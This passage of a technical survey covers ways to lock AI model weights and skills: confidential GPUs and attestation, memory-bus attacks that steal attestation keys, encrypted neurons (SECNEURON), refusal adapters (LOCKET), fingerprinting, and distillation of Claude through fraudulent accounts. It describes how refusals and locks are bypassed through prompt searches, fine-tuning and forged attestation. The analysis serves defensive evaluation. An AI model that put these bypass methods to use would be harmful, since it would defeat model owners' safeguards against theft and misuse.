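Stronger masks require more memory and computing time. *Maverick* (2026), a competing system, reports a test of MOSAIC's code on one trusted and three untrusted NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPUs. MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs to hold its masked weights, which take up about 290 gigabytes. For each token, the untrusted GPUs worked for 479 milliseconds and the trusted one for 43, so the model produced about two tokens per second.

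*Maverick* generated text 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC with a single untrusted GPU, but this overstates its advantage because its times, unlike MOSAIC's, leave out the preparation of its masks. *Maverick* can also check that the GPU calculated correctly and gives exact results, whereas MOSAIC adds a little noise to its outputs. According to the summary on zkSecurity, MOSAIC still matched the unprotected model on a programming test. A commenter there objected that one test reveals little about long answers, in which small errors could build up.

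## Running the whole model inside protected hardware or on encrypted data

Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU leaves disguised weights on the GPU, where a thief can study them. On recent servers, the owner can instead run the whole model inside one protected boundary that includes the GPU, which chipmakers call confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting the server compute with encrypted weights without ever decrypting them, but it is far slower.

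### Attestation and key release

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company's software can't read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Before the owner releases the model's decryption key, the processor and the GPU must each prove that they are genuine and running approved software, a process called attestation.

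*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program checks an NVIDIA GPU. The program sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report. The GPU returns fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signed together with that number. It creates the signing key at startup and certifies it with a permanent key built into the chip. The program verifies the signatures, queries NVIDIA for revoked certificates, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's reference list for that firmware and driver.

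The processor signs a similar report, called a quote, about the virtual machine. If both reports pass, the key server sends the key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

Attestation shows which software started, but not who can access it later. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore checks the AI application separately and gives the key only to it. EnclaveX also disables the operating system's functions for copying out memory.

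### Is GPU memory encrypted?

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) write that the weights stay encrypted everywhere, including in GPU memory. This contradicts Jain and colleagues, who describe that memory as access-controlled but unencrypted.

NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues, except on the RTX PRO 6000. The August 2025 release notes mention encrypted traffic to GPU memory for that GPU, but not for the Hopper GPUs or the B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). The likely reason is that the RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips, whereas the H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA considers the H100's memory out of reach of common probing tools and doesn't encrypt it. For the B200, the lack of memory encryption is inferred from its omission from the release notes.

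The confusion may come partly from NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) mention in passing keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the encryption they explain applies to data entering or leaving the GPU. Asad and Grunseid's list of encrypted boundaries doesn't include GPU memory either.

| Where the weights are | H100, H200 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
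|---|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Plain | Encrypted | – |
| GPU memory | Plain, with restricted access | Probably plain, with restricted access | Encrypted |

The link between the processor and GPU encrypts data using AES with a counter that changes for every message. Without the counter, repeated messages would look the same when encrypted, and an observer could learn from the repeats, which Nertney and Mandakolathur call "unacceptable".

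### The cost in speed

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs of two models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. With protection, the first token took 21.8% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8% longer for the 30-billion-parameter model. They report that throughput fell by 17.7% and 21.1%, but they calculated these percentages relative to the protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%.

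| Measured by | GPU | Model size (billions of parameters) | Conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 | Batches of 1 to 64 requests | 73.9% to 35.2% more time between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 | Standard software | 34% to 39% less throughput |
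| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72 | Adapted software | Under 1% less throughput in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229 | Adapted software, long answers | 1.5% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |

Much of this range comes from software. The processor sends the GPU its work in small pieces, and Asad and Grunseid found that each piece takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 pieces for each new token, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on top of the normal 4.51. Bundling the pieces removes most of this delay. In an artificial test, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

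The 34% to 39% loss arose instead because protected mode made the GPU wait while each finished token was copied back to the processor. Standard software normally makes this copy while the GPU works on the next token. Adapted software fixed the problem. Some of the slowdown measured on older GPUs may therefore come from untuned software, although none of these tests ran the same adapted software on both generations. Protected mode still reduced performance by 10% to 13% when training a model on eight B200s, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

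The lowest reported performance losses come from people with a commercial interest in them. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its own 14 throughput measurements reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%.

### Devices on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor's side of the boundary. Each uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its main memory. The processor encrypts everything it stores in that memory, but without a changing counter like the one used on the GPU link. The equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that the same value stored at the same address therefore always produces the same encrypted result.

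An attacker can exploit this by building a dictionary. If a secret can take only 16 values, the attacker stores each value at an address, notes its encrypted form, and later recognises the secret when the processor writes it to the same address. This wouldn't work directly on most weights, because an AES block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations. But signing software often handles its key in small pieces, so a dictionary can reveal the key that signs attestation reports.

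| Attack | What the device does | Platforms | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads memory traffic | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Alters memory traffic | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Mainly the ability to tamper with protected data |
| TEE.fail | Reads memory traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys |

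SGX is an older Intel enclave that protects a single program, and SEV is AMD's family of protections for virtual machines. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's device costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand parts. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen attestation key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without the enclave's protection.

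TEE.fail matters most for AI models because it reaches the processors that confidential GPUs depend on. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to run AI work without protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that the attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access to the machine. An outsider would struggle to get both, but a dishonest cloud operator already has them.

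For a locked model, a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak of a few weights. The attacker can sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and the owner's server will send it the decryption key, so the attacker doesn't have to break into GPU memory. Owners can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines in buildings they trust, but then they depend on the buildings' physical security as well as on attestation.

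Intel's 2025 statement on TEE.fail repeats that its products aren't meant to resist such physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but its white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, lists stopping devices on memory buses from leaking data or code as a goal. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD for that part of the protection, which they don't promise.

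A changing counter for each block of main memory would stop the dictionary from working, but the processor would have to store the counters, protect them and fetch them along with the data, which would take up memory and slow the server down. Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for owners who trust the data centre and fear only its other customers, but it is much less reassuring for those who chose confidential computing because they don't trust the operator.

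### Shuffling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, the 2026 system by Jain and colleagues, protects models on GPUs with or without a protected mode. It scatters the weights in memory instead of encrypting them. Serving software normally stores a model in long unbroken stretches of memory, in the order of its layers, so someone who copies the raw memory can find where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and spreads their two-megabyte pages around the GPU's memory. It also fills the link to the processor with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

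In tests on L40S GPUs, the share of a model's memory stored contiguously fell from over 90% to under 3%. Answers took no longer, but loading an 8-billion-parameter model took about nine seconds more. An attacker needed over eight minutes, instead of 45 seconds, to copy 48 gigabytes over the link.

Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copied memory. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed even on 64 megabytes with it. However, their attack tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer, and the 32 pages in 64 megabytes have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. If the model comes from a public one, a cleverer attacker could probably avoid this search by matching each page, which holds about a million unencrypted weights, to the public weights, much as ArrowMatch matches columns.

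Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft difficult, not impossible. CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system can be trusted, because anyone who controls it can look up where each page went.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Many homomorphic encryption schemes build on Learning with Errors, the problem that ArrowCloak's designers invoked. A toy version uses a single secret number, s = 7. To encrypt a number m, the key holder picks a random number a and a small error e, and calculates

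b = a·s + e + 100·m (mod 1000)

The encrypted number is the pair (a, b). The neuron from the first section has weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1:

| Secret number | a | e | Encrypted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3 | 12 | 1 | (12, 385) |
| Weight −2 | 45 | 2 | (45, 117) |
| Bias −1 | 30 | −1 | (30, 109) |

For the inputs 2 and 1, the server doubles the first pair and adds the other two, which gives (99, 996). It learns neither the weights nor the result. The key holder calculates 996 − 99·7 = 303, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 3, the neuron's correct sum.

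The errors have added up to 3 as well. If they reached 50, rounding could give the wrong answer, so practical schemes regularly run a computationally intensive step to shrink them. ReLU isn't a sum or a product, so the server has to approximate it or use a more complicated procedure.

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times for both computing on encrypted data and multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of the data. They consider both impractical for interactive models with billions of parameters. Without protection, the 30-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested produced about 50 tokens per second per request. A slowdown in that range would mean waiting roughly two seconds to more than three minutes for each token, though the actual delay depends on the model and the scheme.

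Running a model on encrypted data locks the model only if the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key. In many designs, the user encrypts a question and keeps the key, while the company running the model can read its weights. That protects the user's privacy but doesn't lock the model. When the owner holds the key instead, the answers come out encrypted under that key, so customers need the owner's help to read every one. The owner can't give them the key because it would also decrypt the weights.

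Even an owner who keeps the key has to be careful about what to decrypt. In the toy scheme, a dishonest customer could send in (12, 385) and claim it was the model's answer. The owner would decrypt it and send back 3, the first weight. The owner therefore needs proof that each result came from running the model. This arrangement suits an owner who rents computers from a cloud company better than one who sells devices that must work offline.

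### Which attackers each approach stops

| Approach | Thief with the locked file | Authorised user who copies | Authorised user with a forbidden purpose | Observer of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | Stopped, unless the thief can forge attestation | Can't read the weights, but can train a copy on the answers | Not stopped | Stops other customers and the host's software, but not memory-bus attacks |
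| CloakLM | Not stopped, because the file has no lock | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slows down anyone who copies raw memory |
| Homomorphic encryption, owner holds the key | Stopped | Can't read the weights if the owner checks what it decrypts, but can train a copy on the answers | Not stopped | Stopped on the machine that runs the model |

Confidential GPUs may still leak information through their power use and electromagnetic emissions. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in protected mode to block another side channel. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from EnclaveX's threat model.

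## Misuse of an unlocked model by authorised users

A key controls who can run a model, but not what they use it for. None of the locks so far distinguishes a hospital doctor asking for a diagnosis from a colleague asking for malware, because both have the same key and the model does the same kind of arithmetic for both.

Someone with a valid key can abuse it in three ways. They can use the model for tasks that the owner or the law forbids. They can share the key with people the owner hasn't approved, or copy the unlocked weights and pass them on, which lets others run the model without a key. *Preventing AI Misuse* cites Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights leaked online in 2023, soon after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

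| Lock | Forbidden tasks | Sharing the key | Passing on the unlocked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sent to the user as data (Deep-Lock) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Key that only one machine can produce (SCCH) | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped if the machine decrypts in ordinary memory |
| Key inside a licensed chip (HPNN) | Not stopped | Stopped until someone extracts the key | Stopped until someone extracts the key |
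| Secure enclave or confidential GPU | Not stopped | Stopped unless the user can forge attestation | Stopped unless the user can forge attestation |

The partial keys of CoreLocker, the scheme by Wang and colleagues that removes a model's largest weights, don't restrict which tasks the model can do either. A customer with a cheaper key gets a model that does the same tasks less accurately.

An enclave hides the key and the weights from the user, who therefore can't give them to anyone else. But the enclave still processes every query, and the user can let other people send queries through the machine. To restrict use, the enclave must also enforce rules about how the model may be used.

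*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each enclave a policy that lists which clients may use the specialist add-ons inside it, and includes a fingerprint of that policy in the attestation report. This still doesn't control what authorised clients use the model for. *KNOX* (2026) also places a monitor inside the protected machine. The monitor blocks every action that the policy for the current prompt doesn't permit, and a language model checks whether actions comply with regulations. This probably works better for controlling an AI agent that acts through software tools than for stopping a user who only wants harmful text.

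### SECNEURON encrypts each skill separately

In *SECNEURON*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) try to lock individual skills. The developer encrypts a language model once, and everyone downloads the same file. Each user then gets keys for only the neurons needed for their permitted tasks.

The scheme is for models that run on the user's own machine, where the user can delete any filter placed around the model and can often get past its refusals with a cleverly worded prompt. Specialising the model doesn't help much either, since CodeLlama, which is fine-tuned for programming, was still good at other tasks in the researchers' tests.

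SECNEURON begins by looking for neurons that matter for one task and not for others. It runs sample texts for each task through the model and records each neuron's average activation, ignoring signs. A neuron's score for a task is

score = activation on this task − λ × highest activation on any other task

where λ sets the penalty for being useful elsewhere. The following example has four neurons, two tasks and λ = 0.5:

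| Neuron | Activation on diagnosis | Activation on code | Diagnosis score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the developer picks the two highest-scoring neurons for each task, diagnosis gets A and C, and code gets B and C. In a real model, the developer keeps adding neurons until their combined scores reach a set share of the total. About 15% of the neurons are enough to control one task.

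The developer then sorts the neurons into four groups that don't overlap: diagnosis only (A), code only (B), both (C) and neither (D). The developer gives each group its own random key and uses AES in counter mode to encrypt the incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias of every neuron in the group.

### Keys that follow a policy

With five tasks there can be 32 such groups, so distributing the right keys manually would be tedious. SECNEURON uses attribute-based encryption, which attaches a policy to each encrypted item. A policy, such as "institution is a hospital AND licence is valid", combines conditions with AND and OR.

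The developer generates a public key and a master secret. The developer uses the public key to encrypt each group key together with its policy, and the master secret to make each user a personal key containing that user's attributes, such as "hospital". A personal key can decrypt the group key only if its attributes satisfy the policy, so no server has to check permissions during decryption. Schemes of this kind usually mix a different random number into each personal key so that two users cannot combine one's hospital attribute with the other's licence.

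Suppose a licensed hospital may use the model for diagnosis but not for writing code:

| Neuron | Who can decrypt it | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A (diagnosis only) | Users with permission for diagnosis | Works |
| B (code only) | Users with permission for code | Stays encrypted |
| C (both) | Users with permission for either task | Works |
| D (neither) | Users with permission for any task | Works |

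The hospital gets C because diagnosis needs it, even though C also helps with code. The lock on code therefore depends entirely on B.

A neuron left encrypted holds seemingly random weights that would spoil the diagnoses, so the hospital's software prunes it. The software can find these neurons by trying all the hospital's keys on every neuron and checking the results, since a wrong key often produces implausibly large weights. It can also download a list of which key fits which neuron. For OPT-6.7b, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the list takes up about half a megabyte and cuts decryption time from 167 seconds to 45.

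If the hospital later gets permission to use code, the developer sends a new personal key of 694 bytes instead of another 6.4-gigabyte model. Withdrawing permission is much harder. Wang and colleagues suggest a household device could switch off some skills when a child uses it, but someone who controls the machine can keep a copy of the neurons they have already decrypted.

### How much of a skill disappears

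Wang and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of tokens in a test text that the model predicts correctly. The table shows some of their results for OPT-6.7b and the larger Gemma-2-27b, with withheld tasks in italics.

| Model | Permitted tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | All | 47.21% | 60.74% | 71.71% | 65.76% | 55.89% |
| OPT-6.7b | Health, maths, stories | 46.28% | *28.88%* | *25.00%* | 62.06% | 55.31% |
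| Gemma-2-27b | All | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Gemma-2-27b | Maths, stories | *21.64%* | *29.44%* | *36.73%* | 82.69% | 55.95% |
| Gemma-2-27b | Email, maths, stories | *27.76%* | 59.95% | *50.75%* | 84.95% | 59.41% |

In the tests with five tasks, only 4 of the 15 scores for withheld tasks were below 25%, and accuracy on permitted tasks fell by up to 4.13 percentage points. These results do not support the researchers' summary that accuracy falls below 25% on withheld tasks and by no more than 2% on permitted ones. The researchers used the same selection threshold for every task and expect better results from adjusting it.

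Token accuracy is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that a model with over 35% accuracy on code could no longer write a meaningful program. This is plausible because much of a program consists of brackets, spaces and repeated names, which are easy to guess. On a collection of malicious code, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%. They also asked Gemma-2-27b, with maths permitted and code withheld, for code that could serve as ransomware, and got nothing usable.

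The lock also reduced leaks of training data. When OPT-6.7b's email skill was withheld, an attack that extracts personal details from the training emails succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%.

### What the proofs leave to experiment

One of SECNEURON's proofs shows that the encrypted neurons reveal nothing useful if both AES in counter mode and the attribute-based scheme are secure. The argument is standard, but it assumes that the developer uses counter mode correctly, and the published description raises doubts about that.

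Counter mode must never use the same number twice with the same key, and each number covers only 16 bytes. A neuron in OPT-6.7b has 4,096 incoming weights, so even at one byte per weight it needs 256 numbers. As described, SECNEURON starts counting at 1 for neuron 1, at 2 for neuron 2 and so on, so neighbouring neurons in a group would share nearly all their numbers. An attacker could then cancel the key by XORing weights encrypted with the same number, as with a reused Deep-Lock key. Giving each neuron its own range of numbers would fix this. The paper also gives the AES key length as 64 bits, probably by mistake, since AES doesn't support that length and the paper's security calculation uses 128 bits.

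The other main proof shows that colluding users can't combine their keys to work out the key for a task that none of them may use. They can still pool the tasks they have, so a hospital and a software company could together have a model that does both diagnosis and code. If their permissions together cover every task, they can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues place this outside the scheme's scope and suggest keeping the keys in an enclave.

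This proof also assumes that every task has its own set of neurons and that removing them disables the task. The researchers prove only that these sets can't total more neurons than the model has. Only experiments can show that neuron B carries the programming skill, and the researchers' experiments measured the pruned model without retraining it.

### Retraining a withheld skill

Wang and colleagues report no fine-tuning attack, which is the most important gap in their evidence. The hospital already has most of the model in working form, including the neurons used for both programming and diagnosis, and it could retrain the model on sample programs that anyone can download.

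Research on similar methods suggests the skill would return. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to recognise names in text, then removed the half of the neurons most closely tied to place names. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes over the training data brought it back to 0.915, partly because neurons that had handled similar concepts took over. This retraining used the full training set, but data isn't scarce for a skill like programming.

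Partial recovery can take much less data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights a model uses to produce harmful answers. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored this ability, because the knowledge itself had remained in the model.

Other ways of removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, have done no better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough training settings. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no method that resists fine-tuning while leaving both neighbouring and unrelated skills intact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the problem as unsolved.

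### Separating skills during training

It may be easier to keep a skill separate from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules always learn from them, while the rest of the network learns only some of the time. Deleting these modules removes most of what the model learned about virology. A company could instead keep them and switch them on only for approved users.

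The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text and on texts about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing the modules for a subject worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and took a fifth of the training compute when the owner needed five versions of the model. When half the texts had no subject label, removing modules worked better than filtering. It left the model only as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

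The removed subjects were also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens as they were in a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the skill. Filtering may also be a weaker standard than it seemed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that an earlier study's evidence for filtering came from how the model's parameters were represented, and reproduces the same apparent resistance in an unfiltered model with little effort.

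El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, hide extra skills in weights that anyone can download. Their secret key lists pairs of neurons and attention heads in different layers that the user must swap, which rearranges about 5% of the parameters. The developer trains both arrangements together, so the model works normally without the key. Further training then teaches the extra skills to the rearranged version, while a penalty keeps the public version from changing.

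A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in this way, and its public version showed no improvement in Spanish. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key but none without it. Knowing up to 90% of the key gave almost no access.

El Feghali and colleagues also fine-tuned the public version on half the biographies, which recovered none of the other half. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't recover the hidden facts. It doesn't show how well the lock protects a skill such as Spanish, because an attacker can train the model on any Spanish text, whereas invented facts can't be worked out from one another. The researchers offer no security proof, and the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves.

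Their key is also very easy to share. For the larger model, it fits in 13 kilobytes, and anyone who receives it gets permanent access to the private skill.

### LOCKET and the trouble with passwords

Developers can also lock a skill by training the model to use it only when the prompt contains a secret password. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) object in *LOCKET* that customers can share the password, that attackers can guess it or extract it from the model, and that every new feature requires retraining. A password is even weaker if users have the weights. El Feghali and colleagues note that a small number of examples is enough to retrain such a model to answer without the password.

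LOCKET is for companies that sell access to a chatbot and want to charge separately for features such as maths. The company's account system checks what the customer has paid for and attaches an adapter for each unpaid feature, so the model needs no password. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights, under 2% of the model's size, that makes the model refuse one kind of question.

To train an adapter, He and colleagues pair questions about the feature with a fixed refusal. They also disturb the model's internal activations in whatever way makes it most likely to answer, and teach it to refuse anyway. A separate penalty keeps the model's replies to general questions the same.

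Adding several adapters together made the model refuse everything, sometimes with just "Sorry, sorry". LOCKET therefore limits the combined adapters' strength in each layer to that of the strongest single adapter.

In a model specialised in maths, locking maths reduced its maths score from 40% to zero. Its score for writing database queries rose from 93% to 95%, its summaries were as good as before, and its general-knowledge score fell from 53% to 51%. In the main tests, which locked up to four features, the largest side effect was a drop of seven percentage points in another model's maths score. This happened because the general-knowledge test that defined one of the locked features contains maths questions. Locking more features did more damage. With seven locked, the maths model's score in philosophy, which wasn't locked, fell from 49% to 34%, and it still correctly answered about 10%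 of the questions in the locked subjects of law, history and psychology.

The most effective attack, a program that searches for prompts that bypass refusals, succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, but in 68% to 97% against He and colleagues' own password-locked models. The researchers counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "unable" as a success, whether or not it was correct.

LOCKET works only if the company runs the model itself, because the lock consists of adapters attached to a complete, unlocked model. Detaching them takes 0.02 seconds, so a customer who had the files could remove the lock immediately. LOCKET also doesn't stop customers from lending each other their accounts or reselling answers.

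Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, also rely on a trusted machine, but they control which parts of the model run. They add private "experts", blocks of neurons that the model uses only when the account system allows it. No private expert ran in 96 tests with denied, missing or faulty permissions. The experts raised the score on one test of software-tool use from 50.7% to 72.0% but made almost no difference on another. Huang and Singh stress that blocking the experts doesn't prove that the public part of the model lacks the skill.

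### Tracing a leak to a customer

An owner who can't prevent sharing may still be able to identify the customer responsible. EncryIP gives each customer a different key for this purpose, while fingerprinting puts a different watermark in each customer's copy.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to give unusual answers to secret questions. Each customer's copy is trained on a different random selection of about a quarter of the questions. To trace a suspicious service to a customer, the owner asks it all the questions and checks which customer's selection best matches the ones that get the unusual answers.

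Customers can try to hide by averaging the weights of their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that this defeats many existing fingerprints, and proposes copies that stop working properly when merged. With more than 2,048 secret questions in total, the owner can still identify at least one of three colluders almost every time. *ZK-Trace* (2026) marks models that detect interference with satellite navigation. It identified the leaker in all 400 trials with 40 customers and traced every pair that merged their copies, but was less successful with larger groups.

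SECNEURON doesn't mark each customer's copy. Customers with the same permissions decrypt identical neurons, so a leaked copy can't be traced to one of them. Marking the copies would mean sending each customer a different file, but the scheme is convenient mainly because everyone downloads the same one.

An owner can trace a model only after it has leaked. They can then sue the customer or end the contract, but they can't recall the copies already online. A fingerprint identifies the customer whose copy leaked, but someone else may have leaked it. Tracing also doesn't help against a customer who uses the model for a forbidden task on their own machine, because no copy leaks.

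### When harmful and harmless uses need the same skill

Supporters of task-level locks see them as a middle way between publishing a model's weights and keeping them on the company's servers. With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study it, but criminals can use it too. Deleting a dangerous skill from the model would also take it away from people with legitimate uses for it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of security professionals, who need a model that finds software flaws in order to fix them. A lock could let them use the skill while withholding it from the public.

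*Preventing AI Misuse* makes a more modest case in its author's reply to a commenter. A government or a large company could probably get past these locks, but many smaller groups couldn't, so regulators would have fewer users to watch.

The main objection is that harmful and harmless uses often draw on the same skill. A phishing email is an ordinary persuasive email with a dishonest purpose, so withholding a group of neurons could not prevent one and still allow the other. Wang and colleagues themselves advise against trying to separate Python from Java, which differ more than an honest email and a dishonest one. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

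Users can also get around the boundaries between tasks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) shows that people can misuse several models together even if each is safe alone. For example, someone could ask a capable model to do the difficult but harmless parts of a harmful task and leave the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model can't guarantee that people will use its remaining answers safely.

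The objection is strongest for general skills such as writing and programming. It is weaker for specialised knowledge such as virology, which most users never need and which made up only about 0.25% of the training text in Roland and colleagues' experiment. Even with a perfect lock on virology, whoever grants permissions would still have to decide which users to trust, and a hospital's licence to treat patients doesn't show what an employee using the model intends to do.

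## Copying a locked model from its outputs

An authorised user who can't read a model's weights can still collect as many pairs of inputs and outputs as the owner allows, and use them to build a surrogate that has no lock. Keeping the weights in an enclave, a chip or encrypted memory doesn't prevent this, because the unlocked model gives the same outputs wherever its weights are stored.

Distillation trains a new network to imitate the locked model's answers. It works on the largest models but gives only an approximate copy. Another method treats the answers as equations and solves them for the weights. This can give an almost exact copy, but so far researchers have managed it only for small networks.

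### Training a surrogate on the answers

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The distiller sends inputs to the original model (the teacher), saves its answers, discards the bad ones, and trains another network (the student) on the rest.

If the teacher gives a probability for each category, training lowers the loss

L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …)

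where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. Suppose the teacher rates a photograph as 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 fox, and the student rates it as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.887, and it reaches its minimum of 0.802 when the student gives the teacher's own numbers. A teacher that answers only "cat" doesn't show the student that the animal looks more like a dog than a fox, so the distiller needs more queries.

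A student model copying a language model learns to predict each token of the teacher's answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. One long answer therefore provides hundreds of training examples, even without the teacher's token probabilities.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a student can learn this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own model R1 into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, which it trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition for American school pupils. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, which takes far more computation.

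The distiller pays mainly for the answers, the accounts needed to get them and the computing power to train the student. Longer answers cost more because providers charge by the token. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market in which Chinese customers get access to Claude, Anthropic's model, at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

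### Distillation through customer accounts

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Uren reports, it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, adds larger campaigns. All the counts in this table are Anthropic's:

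| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
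| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

These numbers are large compared with the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, but not every exchange became a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the answers. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean and grade training data, and Alibaba also used it to build research software. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures for the gains.

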